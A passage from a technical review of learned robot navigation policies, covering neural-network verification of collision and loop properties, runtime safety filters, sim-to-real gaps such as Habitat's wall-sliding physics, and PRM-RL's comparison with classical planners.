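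Two experiments in *Beyond Specialization* show how the reward affected success in mazes, although the paper doesn't compare them itself. Both trained the same network on the same four kinds of map. The first rewarded the policy for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, which can favour driving into a dead end. The second rewarded progress along a planned route, which suits mazes better. However, success in mazes was 76.7% with the first reward and only 70.3% with the second, because the policy couldn't observe the route it was rewarded for following. Success rose to 98.8% when the policy also received the route's direction as an input.

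Hajizadeh, Pourrafi Arabani and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, isolated the same kind of effect. Their learned policy chooses nearby subgoals, and a model predictive controller drives to them while keeping a set distance from obstacles. The controller sometimes fails to find an acceptable way to do this. The reward already penalised these failures, but the policy had no direct information about them when it chose the next subgoal. The team gave the policy one extra input, which recorded whether the controller had failed since the last choice. With the reward and the controller unchanged, the policy with this input succeeded more often in all three matched pairs of training runs.

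## Formal verification of trained navigation policies

The success rates reported so far come from samples of drives, which may not include a rare situation in which the policy drives into a wall. A neural-network verifier searches a whole range of inputs for one that produces a forbidden output, or proves that there is none.

### How a verifier searches a network

Suppose a tiny policy receives two numbers, the distance $f$ to the obstacle ahead and the distance $g$ to the goal, both in metres. It turns unless its score for driving forward is above 0.1:

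$$\text{forward}=\max(0,\,f-0.3)+\max(0,\,g-0.8).$$

The designers want to know whether the robot ever drives forward when an obstacle is 0.135 to 0.185 metres ahead and the goal is 0.2 to 1 metre away. The first term is 0 throughout this range, so the score equals the second term, which is 0 if $g$ is at most 0.8 and $g-0.8$ if $g$ is larger. The score exceeds 0.1, and the robot drives forward, when the goal is more than 0.9 metres away. The verifier therefore returns a counterexample such as $f=0.15$, $g=0.95$, where the robot hits the obstacle because the goal is far away. Tests with goals no more than 0.9 metres away would not reveal this collision.

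Each $\max(0,\cdot)$ unit, or ReLU, doubles the number of possible cases, so 32 of them allow up to 4.3 billion. Verifiers rule out most cases without examining each one, but verification is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with network size. Many tools save time by computing bounds on the output over the whole input range. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the range into smaller pieces and computes bounds for each.

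### A query for collisions

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, applied this method to policies for a version of the TurtleBot3 robot measuring about 14 by 18 cm. The policy receives seven lidar readings, taken 30 degrees apart with a range of 1 metre, and the distance and direction of the goal. Its three actions are to move 5 cm forward, turn 30 degrees left, and turn 30 degrees right. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units.

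The team trained policies with DDQN, PPO and Reinforce, an older algorithm that adjusts the policy directly from the rewards of complete episodes. They ran each algorithm from 52 random seeds and kept five checkpoints per run, giving 780 policies. All had succeeded in at least 96% of training episodes, so there was little reason to prefer one over another based on success rate.

Each of the three collision queries covers one of the three front beams. In each query, that beam detects an obstacle 0.135 to 0.185 metres from the lidar, and all the others read at least 0.2 metres, so the robot has room to turn. The forbidden output is "forward", which at this distance leads to a collision within two steps.

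This check only has to consider one decision because the robot turns on the spot and can hit something only by moving forward. If no reading in the range makes the policy drive forward, the policy won't make this mistake in any building.

### Ruling out loops instead of proving arrival

Computer scientists call "never collide" a safety property and "eventually arrive" a liveness property. No single decision can violate the liveness property, because a turn away from the goal may be the start of a necessary detour. To check this property, a verifier would have to follow the robot's moves until it arrived, and without a map it can't work out what the lidar would detect after each move.

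Amir and colleagues instead check whether a robot can turn on the spot forever, which is one way of never arriving. Their policies have no memory and always choose the highest-scoring action, so a robot that returns to an earlier reading without moving will repeat the same turns indefinitely. They use one query to check for a right turn followed by a left turn, and two to check for 12 turns in the same direction, which make a full circle.

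The verifier links copies of the network, one for each step. Each turn rotates the robot by exactly the angle between two adjacent beams, so six of the seven readings shift by one beam and only one is new. The verifier can therefore easily connect successive inputs without a map.

The three loop types cover every way the robot can turn on the spot forever. The policy always turns the same way at a given heading, so the robot either keeps turning in full circles or alternates between two neighbouring headings. The queries don't cover loops in which the robot changes position, such as circling a pillar.

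### How the 780 policies differed

Amir and colleagues ran all six queries on every policy using Marabou, an existing verifier, with a limit of 12 hours per query. The table gives the number of policies, out of 260 per algorithm, for which Marabou found a violation.

| Query | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle straight ahead | 248 | 254 | 197 |
| Obstacle ahead, to the left | 259 | 255 | 196 |
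| Obstacle ahead, to the right | 258 | 252 | 207 |
| Alternating turns | 260 | 145 | 214 |
| Full circle to the left | 56 (127 undecided) | 5 (70 undecided) | 26 (36 undecided) |
| Full circle to the right | 56 (143 undecided) | 120 (43 undecided) | 30 (32 undecided) |

Of the 780 policies, 752 failed at least one collision query. Only two passed all six queries, both trained with PPO.

To compare the two policies, the team searched for the shortest distance to an obstacle straight ahead at which each could still drive forward. One could do so at just over 0.42 metres, while the other never did with an obstacle closer than 0.88 metres. The more cautious policy may be unable to reach a goal close to a wall, although it had passed the same checks as the other and had a similar success rate in training.

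Training also showed forgetting, where a policy passed the check but a later checkpoint from the same run failed it. The team looked for this for each seed and each direction of turning in a full circle, which gave 104 possible cases per algorithm. It happened 21 times with DDQN, 10 times with Reinforce and once with PPO. A success rate above 96% would not have revealed this loss.

The team also compared verification with a gradient attack, which changes an input step by step to push the network towards the forbidden output. The attack found 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier found. It ran only once per query, starting from the middle of the input range, so more starting points might have narrowed the gap. Even with more starting points, though, the attack could not prove that no violation exists.

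A policy can pass a query and still violate the property being checked, because the team counted only strong violations. In the collision queries, a violation counted only if "forward" beat the other actions by a margin larger than the winning margin in 75% of the policy's ordinary decisions. A policy that chose "forward" by a smaller margin would pass and still hit the obstacle.

The reward may explain some of the failures. At each step, the robot receives 3 times the distance it gains towards its goal, minus 0.001, with +1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. If distance is in metres, a robot that drives 1 metre towards its goal and then crashes earns about +2 before discounting, while one that keeps turning on the spot earns slightly less than 0. Verification cannot establish whether the reward or the training caused a bad decision.

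Amir and colleagues confirmed on a physical TurtleBot that policies their method had flagged did collide or get stuck in loops. They do not report how many trials they ran, so this shows that the flaws are real but not how often they would affect an ordinary drive.

### Larger policies and longer drives

Checking a whole drive requires a model of the robot and its surroundings, in addition to the network itself. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) attempted this in *Case Study* for a small racing car that uses lidar to steer through a hallway with right-angle turns. They wanted to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range, would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for 7 seconds.

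Their tool proved this for seven of 12 controllers that used 21 lidar beams. Based on their reported times, each proof took roughly 40 to 115 processor-hours. With 41 beams, the tool almost completed one proof, and with 61 it completed none. A full scan from the car's lidar has 1,081 beams. The tool spent about a tenth of its time on the network and most of the rest working out which wall each beam might hit.

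The proofs were also poor predictors of how the real car would drive. With shiny surfaces covered, the seven verified controllers avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs, and the other five did so in 45 of 50, almost the same rate. With the surfaces uncovered, two of the verified controllers crashed in 18 of their 20 runs. The proofs relied on a model in which every lidar beam measured its distance correctly, but reflections made the real lidar miss walls.

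The VIA experiment by He and colleagues verified less but handled continuous speeds. Their tool computed guaranteed bounds on the speeds a policy could choose if each input was off by up to 0.01. They then picked nine combinations of speeds within those bounds and simulated each for one control step. The nine simulations are a sample, so the proof covers only the bounds. They limited each layer of the network to 26 units to keep verification feasible, and checking one drive still took almost 4 minutes.

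They report the share of positions along a drive that pass this check, but this share predicts collisions poorly. Plain TD3 passed at 98.4% of positions and collided in 15% of drives, while RCPO passed at 97.4% and collided in 4%. When VIA moved from simulation to a real robot, its collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, but its pass rate stayed at about 99%. A drive has about 90 positions, so even a 99% pass rate means nearly one unsafe position per drive.

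The tools have improved since Ivanov and colleagues' study, mainly for single decisions. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) find that methods based on bounds scale better than exact solvers on small control tasks. They also report that multi-step verification still lacks standard benchmarks, and that transformers are hard to verify because their attention layers, unlike ReLU networks, are not piecewise linear. AutoRL's path-following policy has 930 hidden units, 29 times as many as each TurtleBot policy.

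### Filters that override unsafe commands

A verifier can reject a policy but doesn't provide a better one. A runtime filter, or shield, checks each command as the robot drives and replaces any that would break a rule. The policy can be any size because the filter checks only its output.

Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built such a filter for lidar navigation. It forbids a turn if a beam on that side reads below a set distance, and limits each forward move to the free space in the robot's path. Rules like these can conflict and leave the robot with no permitted command, so before deployment the team used a solver to prove that, for every possible reading, at least one command satisfies all the rules. The proof assumes that the robot moves exactly as its motion model predicts.

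Testing alone could miss such conflicts. In one version, the filter never ran out of permitted commands in 500 test episodes, but the solver showed that it could run out. That version divided the possible actions into 30 groups and forbade repeating any of the last 100 moves at the same spot, so the robot could probably use up all 30 groups.

The collision rules reduced one trained policy's collision rate from 3% to 0 and left its success rate at 87%. They reduced the collision rate of a policy without lidar data from 78% to 0 but raised its success rate only from 22% to 40%. In the remaining drives, the robot moved back and forth in front of obstacles until time ran out. Forbidding recent moves raised the success rate to 47%, and choosing the permitted turn closest to the policy's own choice raised it to 69%. About 1% of drives then ended in a collision, which Kim and colleagues attribute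 to obstacles between the lidar beams.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses verification to find the regions of input where a policy may act unsafely, then runs the filter only in those regions to save computing time.

Many other filters use a control barrier function, a number $h$ that is positive in safe positions and zero at the edge of the safe region. For an obstacle at distance $r$ and a safety distance $d$, one choice is $h=r^2-d^2$. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

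$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and α sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. With $d=0.5$ metres and α = 1 per second, a robot heading straight for the obstacle may drive at up to 0.375 m/s from 1 metre away, 0.09 m/s from 0.6 metres, and not at all from 0.5 metres. If the policy chooses a faster speed, the filter makes the smallest change that satisfies the condition.

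Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) combined a filter of this kind with verification in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*. They collect the situations in which a policy collided during training, estimate which regions of nearby inputs also lead to unsafe actions, and use those regions to set the safety distance. On a real TurtleBot3, the filter reduced collisions from 24.9% to 0% and raised success from 72.7% to 100%.

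These are averages over ten trajectories. If that means ten drives in total, a robot that collides on a quarter of its drives would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a collision. The printed safety condition also treats turning as if it moved the robot sideways, which contradicts the paper's own equations of motion. The absence of collisions is therefore better read as a test result than as proof that the filter prevents them. The team notes that the filter can help a robot get unstuck but adds no navigation skill.

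Other recent filters differ in how much they guarantee:

- *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested a poorly trained driving policy in four simulated traffic scenarios. It averaged between 7 and 29 collisions per scenario without the filter and none with it, over five 30-second runs each.
- *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) learns both the robot's dynamics and the safety condition. Its filter can always find a command within the motors' limits because it may relax the safety condition when necessary. It removed every unsafe episode from a racing task, but the guarantee that a command exists doesn't mean that the command is safe.
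- *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that on a real robot the barrier value briefly became negative, and an extra margin prevented a collision. It says that a formal guarantee would require verifying the learned barrier function too.
- *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter that needs only a camera. It made several policies safer in simulation and on a real robot, but leaves transfer to unseen environments to future work.

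### Inputs that may never occur

A verifier counts a violation even if the robot would almost never encounter it. For the TurtleBot, any combination of seven distances is possible in principle, since someone could place objects to produce it. That assumption is harder to defend for AutoRL's point-to-point policy, which receives 192 lidar readings from three successive scans. Neighbouring beams often hit the same wall and successive scans have to agree, so most combinations of readings could never occur, and a counterexample may contain readings that no building could produce. To exclude such cases, the designers would need a model of possible scans, which could be wrong, as the racing car's was.

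Policies with memory have the same difficulty, because their decisions also depend on an internal state. Marzari and colleagues explain in their survey that current methods may include internal states that no real drive could produce. Including these states leads to false alarms or to guarantees too cautious to be useful.

A single counterexample also doesn't show how common the failure is, so some methods estimate the whole set of unsafe inputs. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method covered about 90% of the unsafe inputs in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. But a robot encounters some readings far more often than others, so the size of this set isn't the probability of a crash.

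### Properties as incomplete specifications

The TurtleBot's beams are almost 10 cm apart at the distance used in the collision queries, so a policy could pass all three queries and still hit a chair leg between two beams. The queries also assume the obstacle stays still, so they don't cover a person stepping in front of the robot.

A policy that always turned left would pass every collision query, so a loop query is needed to reject it. The cautious policy that stayed 0.88 metres from obstacles also passed the loop queries, and only the test of how close it would drive distinguished it from the other policies. Each added property excludes a failure that somebody has thought of. Unlike reward terms, these properties don't need weights, because a policy has to satisfy all of them. But the designers still have to decide how closely the robot should be able to approach an obstacle.

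## The same policies tested in simulation and on robots

The verified racing car crashed into shiny walls because the proof relied on an inaccurate model of its lidar. Training in simulation carries a similar risk, because a policy learns whatever works in the simulator. Researchers measure the sim-to-real gap, the resulting difference in performance, by running the same policy in a real room and in a virtual copy of it.

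### Near-perfect navigation in simulation

By 2019, PointGoal navigation, a simulated version of the P2P task, looked nearly solved. The robot receives camera images and the exact distance and direction of its goal, but no map. It can drive 25 cm forward, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained policies for this task by running PPO on 64 graphics cards at once. In under three days they collected 2.5 billion steps, equivalent to 80 years at one step per second.

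Without a map, one policy reached 99.9% of its goals in scanned buildings that weren't part of the training, and the best SPL was 0.97. Wijmans and colleagues considered the task essentially solved, provided the robot knows its position. When the policy had only a colour camera and no position sensor, its SPL was 0.15 after the same amount of training.

At each step, the policy's reward was the reduction in its remaining route, in metres, minus 0.01. At the end of the episode, it received 2.5 times its SPL. The reward had no term for collisions.

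### A laboratory and its virtual copy

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, tested whether a policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot. They arranged cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory in three layouts and scanned each layout with a 3D camera, which took about ten minutes. They then ran nine policies three times on each of five routes per layout, both on a robot in the laboratory and in simulation using the scans. This came to 405 robot runs of about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours, and as many simulated runs.

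The robot was a LoCoBot, which is low-cost and wheeled. The team gave the simulated robot the same size and camera. They also increased each turn from 10 to 30 degrees, because every stop and start added to the error in the real robot's position estimate. They trained all nine policies for 500 million steps with DD-PPO. The policies differed in their input (colour images, depth images, or depth estimated from colour images) and in the simulator settings during training.

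For policy $i$, let $s_i$ be its score in simulation and $r_i$ its score on the robot. Kadian and colleagues measured how well one predicts the other with the ordinary (Pearson) correlation,

$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2\,\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}},$$

where the bars mark averages over the nine policies. At 1, the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones. At 0, there is no linear relationship.

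They began with the simulator settings of the Habitat Challenge 2019, a public competition that took place entirely in simulation. The correlation between simulated and robot results was 0.603 for SPL and only 0.18 for success. Of the 36 pairs of policies, 9 changed order by SPL between simulation and the robot. The correlation for success was so low partly because all but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their simulated success rates barely differed, while their success rates on the robot differed widely.

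### How the policies slid along walls

When the simulated robot drove into an obstacle, it slid along the surface instead of stopping. Many simulators and video games work this way because it makes movement smooth for human players. The policies learned to use it as a shortcut:

1. The robot is touching an obstacle, and the policy commands another 25 cm forward, partly into the obstacle.
2. The simulator moves the robot along the surface to a new position. A real LoCoBot would stop, because its bump sensors halt it on contact.
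3. The simulator records the length of the step as the straight line between the old and new positions. If the robot has slid round a corner, that line cuts through the obstacle.
4. The shortest path used to calculate SPL has to go round the obstacle, so the robot's recorded path can be shorter than the supposedly shortest one.

For example, a robot that slides 15 cm to the corner of a box and 10 cm along the next side has travelled 25 cm, but the simulator records only 18 cm. SPL can't exceed 1 in any episode, so a policy gains nothing if its total recorded path is shorter than the shortest path. But the 7 cm saved can still offset a detour elsewhere on the route.

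The DD-PPO reward also did little to discourage contact. Suppose the robot is heading 30 degrees into a wall that leads towards its goal, and the simulator keeps the part of the motion parallel to the wall. Each forward command moves the robot about 22 cm and earns a reward of 0.21. Sliding along a metre of wall takes five steps, the same as turning parallel to the wall first and then driving. If the simulator instead stops the robot on contact, each forward command into the wall earns −0.01, and the policy has to learn to turn.

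### A reward problem or a simulator problem

In the simulator, the policies earned their reward as written and also did well by the true objective, since a sliding robot reached its goal with a high SPL. The same behaviour would leave a real robot stuck against a wall. This conflict between two environments isn't reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because their definition compares two rewards in the same environment.

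Most of the fault therefore lies with the simulated physics, but some lies in the scoring, which measured path length along a path that cut through obstacles and did not penalise collisions. A collision penalty would have discouraged sliding even with the faulty physics. But the team would have had to choose the size of the penalty, and the simulator would still have overrated any policy that occasionally brushed a wall. Correcting the physics required no new reward weight and also made the simulator a better test.

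### What the repair changed

Kadian and colleagues changed the simulator so that the robot stops when it hits something. They then tested 11 levels of random movement error with sliding on and off. The correlations were highest with sliding off and no movement error, at 0.875 for SPL and 0.844 for success. The number of reversed pairs fell from 9 to 5. This search needed no new robot runs because the policies stayed the same, and testing them in the simulator took less than a minute.

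The table gives the average SPL of each policy in the laboratory and its virtual copy. "Noise" is the random movement error during training.

| Input | Training | Simulated, sliding on | Simulated, sliding off | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
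| Estimated depth | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, half noise | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Estimated depth | No sliding, full noise | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Colour | Sliding, no noise | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Colour | No sliding, half noise | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Colour | No sliding, full noise | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The three policies trained with sliding had an average SPL of 0.61 on the robot, compared with 0.55 for the other six, though their SPL fell more between the challenge simulator and the robot (by 0.16 on average, against 0.08). These averages look milder than the failure Kadian and colleagues describe when they write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world". The training conditions also differed in noise, so the comparison doesn't show that sliding helps training. It does suggest that sliding did more to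 make the simulator a less reliable test than to make the policies worse.

One reason may be that a room with some cardboard boxes has little to slide along. The team also ran the policies in Gibson, a collection of scanned homes, offices and other buildings, many of them furnished. There, switching sliding off reduced the average SPL from 0.61 to 0.34 for the policies trained with sliding, and from 0.63 to 0.46 for those trained without it.

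The repair therefore took little work, but it made the field's results look much less impressive. One of the depth policies had an SPL of 0.23 on Gibson routes longer than 10 metres, whereas a DD-PPO policy had scored about 0.95 on routes of 20 to 25 metres. The two tests differed in more than sliding, because the LoCoBot is wider than the challenge's simulated robot, turns in larger steps and had less time to reach its goal.

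### Randomising or simplifying the simulator

Domain randomisation varies the simulator at random during training, in the hope that reality will fall within the range of variation. The random errors that AutoRL adds to lidar readings and speeds are a simple form of it. In the table above, the policy trained with full noise had a higher SPL on the robot than the one trained with half noise, by 0.11 to 0.15, for all three kinds of input. Yet the simulator predicted real performance best with no noise. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model doesn't match the real robot's errors. If so, inaccurate noise can make a policy more robust while making the simulator a worse test. With only one policy for each combination, some of the improvement could be luck.

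In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) found that policies trained with less realistic physics worked better on real robots. Their policies used camera images to choose a four-legged robot's speeds once a second. In the detailed simulation, a walking controller converted these speeds into joint forces, and a physics engine calculated the motion 240 times a second. The simple simulation was kinematic, like the one in the PRM-RL paper, and left the robot in place if a move would make it hit something.

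The team then tested the policies on Boston Dynamics' Spot robot in a 325-square-metre lobby. For each type of policy, three separately trained policies each drove five routes averaging 10 metres, making 15 runs. Policies trained in the simple simulation succeeded in every run. Those trained in the detailed simulation succeeded in 40% or 67% of runs, depending on which of two simulators they had trained in. Policies trained in the detailed version of Habitat, the simulator with the sliding problem, came within 20 cm of an obstacle 41.2 times per run, compared with 3.1 times for those trained in its simple version.

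Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulation was so fast that, in one comparison, policies trained on ten times as many steps in less than half the time. The policies from the detailed simulation had also adapted to the quirks of the physics engine they trained with. In tests with another simulated robot, their success rate fell from 49.8% to 22.3% when they moved from one detailed simulator to the other. The two kinds of policy never trained on equal numbers of steps, so we can't tell from this experiment how much each reason contributed. Faster simulators could reduce the advantage of simple physics.

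The result depends on the robot having a good walking controller of its own, as Spot does. The simple simulation also left out joints and friction, but it kept the robot from moving through walls or sliding along them.

Making training slightly more realistic raised SPL on the robot by about 5 percentage points. The team gave Spot 6,000 random speed commands, recorded how far its actual speeds differed from them, and added errors of that size during training. *EIDA* (2026) extends this approach by learning the mismatch between commanded and executed motion from real runs and building it into a lightweight simulator.

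Correcting the simulator may also require less real data than retraining the policy. In *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Truong, Chernova and Batra (2021) used 5,000 samples to learn corrections for camera images and movements, and matched a policy retrained on 585,000 samples. Collecting 5,000 samples on a robot would take 7 hours, compared with 836 hours for 585,000. However, pandemic restrictions kept the team from using a robot, so a second, noisier simulation stood in for reality.

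### Position, timing and appearance

Simulators usually give the robot its exact position. In 45 tests, Kadian and colleagues found an average position error of about 40 cm when the LoCoBot relied on its wheels and motion sensors, and about 7 cm when it used an added lidar. The robot had to stop within 20 cm of its goal, so a 40 cm error could make even a perfect policy fail.

*NavRL++* (2026) measured the effect of several other problems by adding them one at a time to a clean simulation. Perception failures reduced the success rate most, by more than 5% at every obstacle density. Slowing the policy to five decisions a second, which means a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 20 cm between decisions, did little harm. At two decisions a second, or 50 cm between decisions, the success rate fell significantly. These tests show how sensitive a policy is to each problem, but not how often the problem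 occurs on a real robot.

A delay between sensing and acting has a similar effect, because the robot responds to a situation that has already changed. *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026) treats such delays as part of the sim-to-real gap and describes earlier work in which policies transferred to a small physical car. Those policies had been trained under varying delays, with timing information in their input.

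The effect of lighting is harder to separate from other visual differences. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) studied visual differences more broadly by running learned navigation policies for industrial robots in a real facility and in its virtual copy. Policies trained in ordinary simulation succeeded in 65.3% of real trials. Training in the virtual copy, with data made more realistic by NVIDIA's Cosmos models, raised this to 91.7%, still 8.3 points below the facility's usual navigation software. The gain can't be attributed to visual appearance alone, because the improved training used a copy of the test building as well as more realistic data.

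### Gaps in both directions

Sadek, Bono and colleagues (2021) also found that training on a copy of the test building helped. In *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots*, they tested PointGoal policies on a LoCoBot in a furnished French castle and a modern office, where the robot had to cope with glass, mirrors, slippery floors and thick carpets. Standard ROS navigation software carried out each movement the policy chose. The team also ran the same routes in simulation, using scans of both buildings.

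| Building | Training | Success, simulated | Success, robot | SPL, simulated | SPL, robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | Other buildings | 73% | 100% | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Castle | This building | 100% | 73% | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Castle | Both | 100% | 91% | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Office | Other buildings | 100% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.32 |
| Office | This building | 70% | 80% | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Office | Both | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | 0.92 |

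In the castle, the policy trained only on other buildings did better on the robot than in simulation, but in the office it did much worse on the robot. Across all six rows, the correlation between simulated and real success is about −0.3, and for SPL it is about 0.2. Six results are too few to say much about the simulator in general, and each comes from only 10 or 11 routes. But a team choosing one policy mainly needs to know which is best, and in both buildings the policy with the highest SPL in simulation also had the highest SPL on the robot.

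Simulation can also be too strict. In *GASE* (2026), which builds simulated scenes from real places, a vision-based navigation model succeeded less often in simulation than in reality because simulated collisions were harsher. This is the opposite of the sliding problem, and correcting one error can lead to the other. A simulator that gives low scores therefore isn't necessarily realistic.

A policy can succeed as often on a robot as in simulation and still drive differently. In *Sim-to-Real Aware End-to-End Learning Environment for Micromobility* (2026), a policy drove a small vehicle through a real corridor at up to 0.3 m/s using only a colour camera. It avoided collisions in every real trial, but its path varied more from side to side than in simulation, which would matter in a narrower corridor.

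*Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (Chua, Scicluna and Paul, 2026) reports a gap for a different task, finding a named object. The system succeeded in 45.5% of 66 trials with Spot on a university floor, compared with a published 53.9% in simulation. The simulated trials took place in other buildings, so this is not a paired test. The system also isn't a reinforcement learning policy. It selects where to search, and Nav2 handles the driving. With 66 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 33% and 58%, so the whole difference could be due to chance.

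Chua and colleagues calculate a success rate of 50.8% in the real trials after excluding five runs that entered off-limits areas and two that the operator stopped for safety. This makes the gap with simulation look smaller, but all the excluded runs were failures, and no failures were excluded from the simulated trials.

### The limits of a small test space

A correlation based on nine policies is imprecise. If those policies were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.41 to 0.97 for the repaired simulator's success correlation of 0.844, and from about −0.55 to 0.75 for the original 0.18. The intervals overlap, but both correlations use the same robot results, so the evidence for an improvement is stronger than the overlap suggests. Kadian and colleagues also chose the best simulator settings using the same nine policies and the same room. Testing those settings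 with new policies in another building would show whether the improvement carries over.

Running more simulations only partly solves this. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a study of robot arms, reduced its uncertainty by running each policy from 200 simulated starting positions. But the number of real trials, which are the slow and expensive part, stayed the same.

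The correlation also leaves out information that matters when choosing a policy. For example, it would be 1 even if the simulator overestimated every policy's SPL by 0.3. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Pearson correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and that it doesn't directly test whether the simulator ranks them correctly. It recommends rank-based measures, including one that penalises misranking two policies more heavily when their real performance differs more.

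Even a precise result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. The laboratory is less than 12 metres from corner to corner, so it is too small for testing long routes. The team used tall boxes that both the camera and the lidar could detect, instead of tables and chairs, which have only narrow legs at lidar height. Kadian and colleagues say the room is suitable for estimating how well a simulator predicts real results, but not for measuring how well a policy navigates.

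A small number of runs can also miss rare failures. Spot succeeded 15 times in a row, but on only five routes in one lobby, and a policy that succeeds only 82% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of matching that streak. In the university trials, Chua and colleagues had to stop Spot twice as it headed for a glass wall that neither the added camera nor the robot's own collision detection had registered. Repeating a paired test in a room without glass could not have revealed that problem.

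## Robot trials with and against classical planners

Comparing a learned policy's results in simulation and reality doesn't show whether a classical planner would have done better. Google's PRM-RL project used a classical planner to choose the route and a learned policy to follow it.

### A roadmap built from test drives

PRM stands for probabilistic roadmap, an older method that scatters random points over the free space on a map and joins nearby points if a straight line between them is clear. Faust, Ramirez and colleagues (2017), in *PRM-RL*, replaced the straight line with test drives:

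1. The software scatters points over the floor plan.
2. For each pair of points up to 10 metres apart, the policy attempts the drive up to 20 times in simulation, with noisy sensors.
3. The roadmap gains an edge between the points only if the success rate reaches a threshold. The edge's length is the average distance of the successful drives.
4. For a trip, an ordinary graph search finds the shortest route, and the policy receives one point at a time as its goal.

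PRM-RL tests whether the policy can drive between two roadmap points before joining them, so an edge can go round a corner. In the later version, *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL*, a roadmap with about 3,300 points had 332,000 edges, compared with 186,000 when the same points were joined by straight lines. The test also rejects routes that look clear on the map but that the policy can't drive reliably.

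The test checks the true objective, arrival without collision, throughout the building, so the designers don't need to know which reward term makes the policy fail at a particular spot.

Building the roadmap takes a lot of computing. For a complex of four connected buildings, 288 by 163 metres, 300 computers took four days to test 1.4 million possible edges, of which 689,000 passed. The roadmap also stays fixed afterwards, so if someone moves a wall, the planner may keep sending the robot through the wall's new position.

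Faust and colleagues tested the first version on 100 random trips in each of three simulated office buildings. It succeeded on 43%, 38% and 56% of them, while a robot driving straight along a conventional roadmap succeeded on 15%, 18% and 8%. Most of the later version's improvement came from using a policy from AutoRL. Its developers reported that this policy raised the average success rate from 49% to 86.5%, and that a denser roadmap that accepted only edges with 20 successes in 20 attempts raised it further, to 91.7%.

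### The comparison with the dynamic window approach

The later paper compared PRM-RL with other methods in the same three buildings, on 250 simulated trips of up to 100 metres in each.

| Method | Success | Path driven ÷ shortest path | Average clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no roadmap | 8.5% | 2.0 | 0.43 m |
| Roadmap, driven in straight lines | 9.5% | 1.1 | 0.28 m |
| Roadmap with potential fields | 28.1% | 1.4 | 0.30 m |
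| Roadmap with the dynamic window approach (DWA) | 40.1% | 6.4 | 0.47 m |
| PRM-RL | 91.7% | 1.1 | 0.42 m |

The 8.5% figure shows how much of the task the roadmap handles. It isn't a fair measure of the policy, which wasn't designed to find a route across a building.

The comparison with DWA changes both the local planner and the roadmap. PRM-RL's roadmap contains only edges that its own policy has driven successfully, while DWA followed a conventional roadmap that nobody had tested with DWA. Testing edges this way doesn't require a learned policy, so the researchers could have built a roadmap from DWA's own test drives. That would have shown how much of the 52-point lead came from the learned policy and how much from testing the edges.

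DWA kept further from obstacles than any other method, but it drove in loops in dead ends, which explains its long paths. The average distances and times imply that DWA drove at about 1.5 m/s and PRM-RL at just under 1 m/s, so either the speed limits differed or the two averages cover different sets of trips.

Chiang and colleagues had already tested a roadmap with DWA in the same three buildings, where it succeeded 80% of the time. Each goal was at least 35 metres from the start in a straight line, so their trips were no easier. But they simulated the robot as a point, while the later paper used a circle with a radius of 0.3 metres. A doorway 0.9 metres wide leaves the circle only 0.15 metres on either side. This could explain part of the difference in success rates, and DWA's settings could explain more.

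The learned method therefore led DWA by 19 points in one paper and 52 in the other, and largely the same team wrote both. Neither paper reports a search over DWA's settings comparable to the 1,000 trials AutoRL used to tune the reward.

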